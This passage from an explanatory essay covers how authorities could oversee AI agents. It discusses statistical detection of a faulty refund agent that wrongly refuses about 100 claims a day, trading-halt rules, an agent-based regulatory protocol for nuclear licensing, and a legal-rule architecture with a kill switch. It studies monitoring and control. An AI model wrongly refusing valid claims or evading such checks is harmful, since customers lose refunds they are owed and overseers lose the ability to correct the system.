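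A less dramatic fault can do a lot of damage in that time. Suppose the shop's agent handles 2,000 claims a day and normally refuses 10% of them. A faulty update raises this to 15%, so the agent wrongly refuses 100 claims a day. Complaints take three weeks to reach the authority, the shop takes 30 days to answer questions, and the authority needs 60 more to decide. Over those 111 days, the agent wrongly refuses about 11,100 claims.

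Software could detect the fault much sooner. If each claim independently has a 10% chance of refusal, the typical random variation in daily refusals is √(2,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 13. An increase of 100 would stand out on the first day. The increase alone wouldn't show whether the agent was faulty or a gang had sent in 100 false claims, but the program could alert someone who might find out.

A regulator could also act before anyone knew the cause. After the flash crash, American exchanges adopted a rule that pauses trading in a share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. The rule requires no judgement about who caused the movement, and traders know the limits in advance. But on 24 August 2015 it halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, which made it harder to price funds whose holdings had stopped trading.

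The harm done by a mistaken pause depends on what the agent does. If the refund agent had to hand refusals to human staff whenever their number was unusual, a false alarm would mean some overtime for the staff. Stopping 40,000 savings agents while the market is falling could leave their owners unable to sell.

### A regulator with agents of its own

If companies can use agents to do more work, regulators can too. Dave and colleagues designed the Regulatory Context Protocol to help them do this in nuclear licensing. It adds rules to A2A for exchanges between the regulator and a company that wants a licence. Each message has a declared type, such as a simple question or a formal request for information, and a confidentiality label. A neutral host keeps every message in a record that also serves as the official file. Agents can draft documents, but a named person must sign anything legally binding.

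The test used one mock application, for software that detects faults in a sodium purification system. In the first exchange, the regulator's agent asked for some technical settings and then for evidence that they worked. The applicant's agent answered both questions in under two minutes, whereas a formal request normally takes 60 to 90 days. In the second exchange, two rounds of questions revealed that the applicant hadn't completed its test reports. The regulator's agent then drafted a formal request and left it for a human reviewer to approve.

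The demonstration shows that the messages and the handover to a person can work. The study didn't measure how often the regulator's agent would miss a safety problem. The same team built the agents on both sides, and no applicant tried to deceive the regulator.

The study's large savings are projections. It estimates that a full reactor design review would cost $21 million to $44 million and take 15 months, compared with a baseline of $89 million and 42 months. The result depends heavily on how much work agents can take over, which Dave and colleagues estimated themselves. In their middle scenario, agents do 72% of the work on complex questions with the shared protocol, and 40% if each side uses its own agents without it. Complex questions account for more than three-quarters of the baseline cost. If agents using the protocol also did only 40% of the work on them, the review's total cost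 would rise from $28 million to about $50 million. That would still be a large saving, but people would do much more of the work.

Expert review also limits the speed of the projected system. The model assumes that experts can review three of the most novel questions a day, so a batch of 252 takes 84 days however quickly the agents write their drafts.

A bigger difficulty is applying the idea outside licensing. An applicant has a good reason to answer the regulator's questions because it wants approval, but a shop under investigation may prefer to delay. The protocol also deliberately prevents each side from reading the other's private files, so the regulator sees only what the applicant chooses to send. Dave and colleagues recognise that a permanent record can still be false. They require agents to cite sources for binding statements, which helps only if the sources are sound and someone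 checks them.

### Legal rules that run with the agent

Blycha and colleagues propose checking an agent's actions against the law as it acts. They argue that MCP and A2A can help establish that an agent has technical permission to do something, but not who is legally responsible or whether that person had the authority to permit it. Their design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, would register each agent under an identified person or organisation. Machine-readable contracts and legal rules would accompany the agent, and software would check each action against the law in force at that moment. Revoking the agent's authority would act as a legal kill switch.

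This could work well for a rule such as "An employee must approve any refund above £100". The software could hold the payment until it found the approval, and no official would need to investigate months later. A rule that the shop must refund faulty goods is harder to enforce this way, because someone has to decide whether the goods are faulty. The design allows for fixed tests and for software that interprets a clause, but that software could make the same mistake as the agent. If a court later rejected its interpretation, the agent might already have applied it to 10,000 customers.

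Registration would also leave out the agents that most need watching unless businesses refused to deal with unregistered ones. Such a refusal would bring back the problems of compulsory identity, including the burden on small developers. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits and leave empirical validation and a formal threat model open. For now the proposal is best read as a detailed design for the judging and enforcing steps, without evidence of how it performs.

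### Dependence on the supervised companies

An authority that adopts these tools may have to buy them from the companies it supervises. The supplier could learn what the authority is investigating from its queries. It could also raise its prices or withdraw a model halfway through a case. Even an honest supplier could release an ordinary update that makes the software assess refunds differently in June than in March.

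Running an open-weight model on the authority's own computers avoids most of this. Dave and colleagues did so to analyse 1,236 nuclear licensing documents with gpt-oss-120b. The authority could keep the same version for a whole investigation and wouldn't have to send confidential records to anyone. But OpenAI made gpt-oss-120b, so it might share blind spots with an agent built on GPT.

An authority can also depend on the firms it examines for data and expertise. The SEC relied on the exchanges to build its audit trail, and the UK's AI Security Institute relies on developers' cooperation. An authority that can't interpret a log may have to ask the operator's engineers, who have an interest in the answer.

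The authority therefore needs enough in-house expertise to test its tools. It could run the software on 3,000 old refusals that officials had already read, of which 100 were wrongful. Suppose the software finds 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 2,900, which is 145. An official would then have 235 cases to read instead of 3,000. At ten minutes each, that would take about one week instead of 13, but the software would still miss ten people with valid claims.
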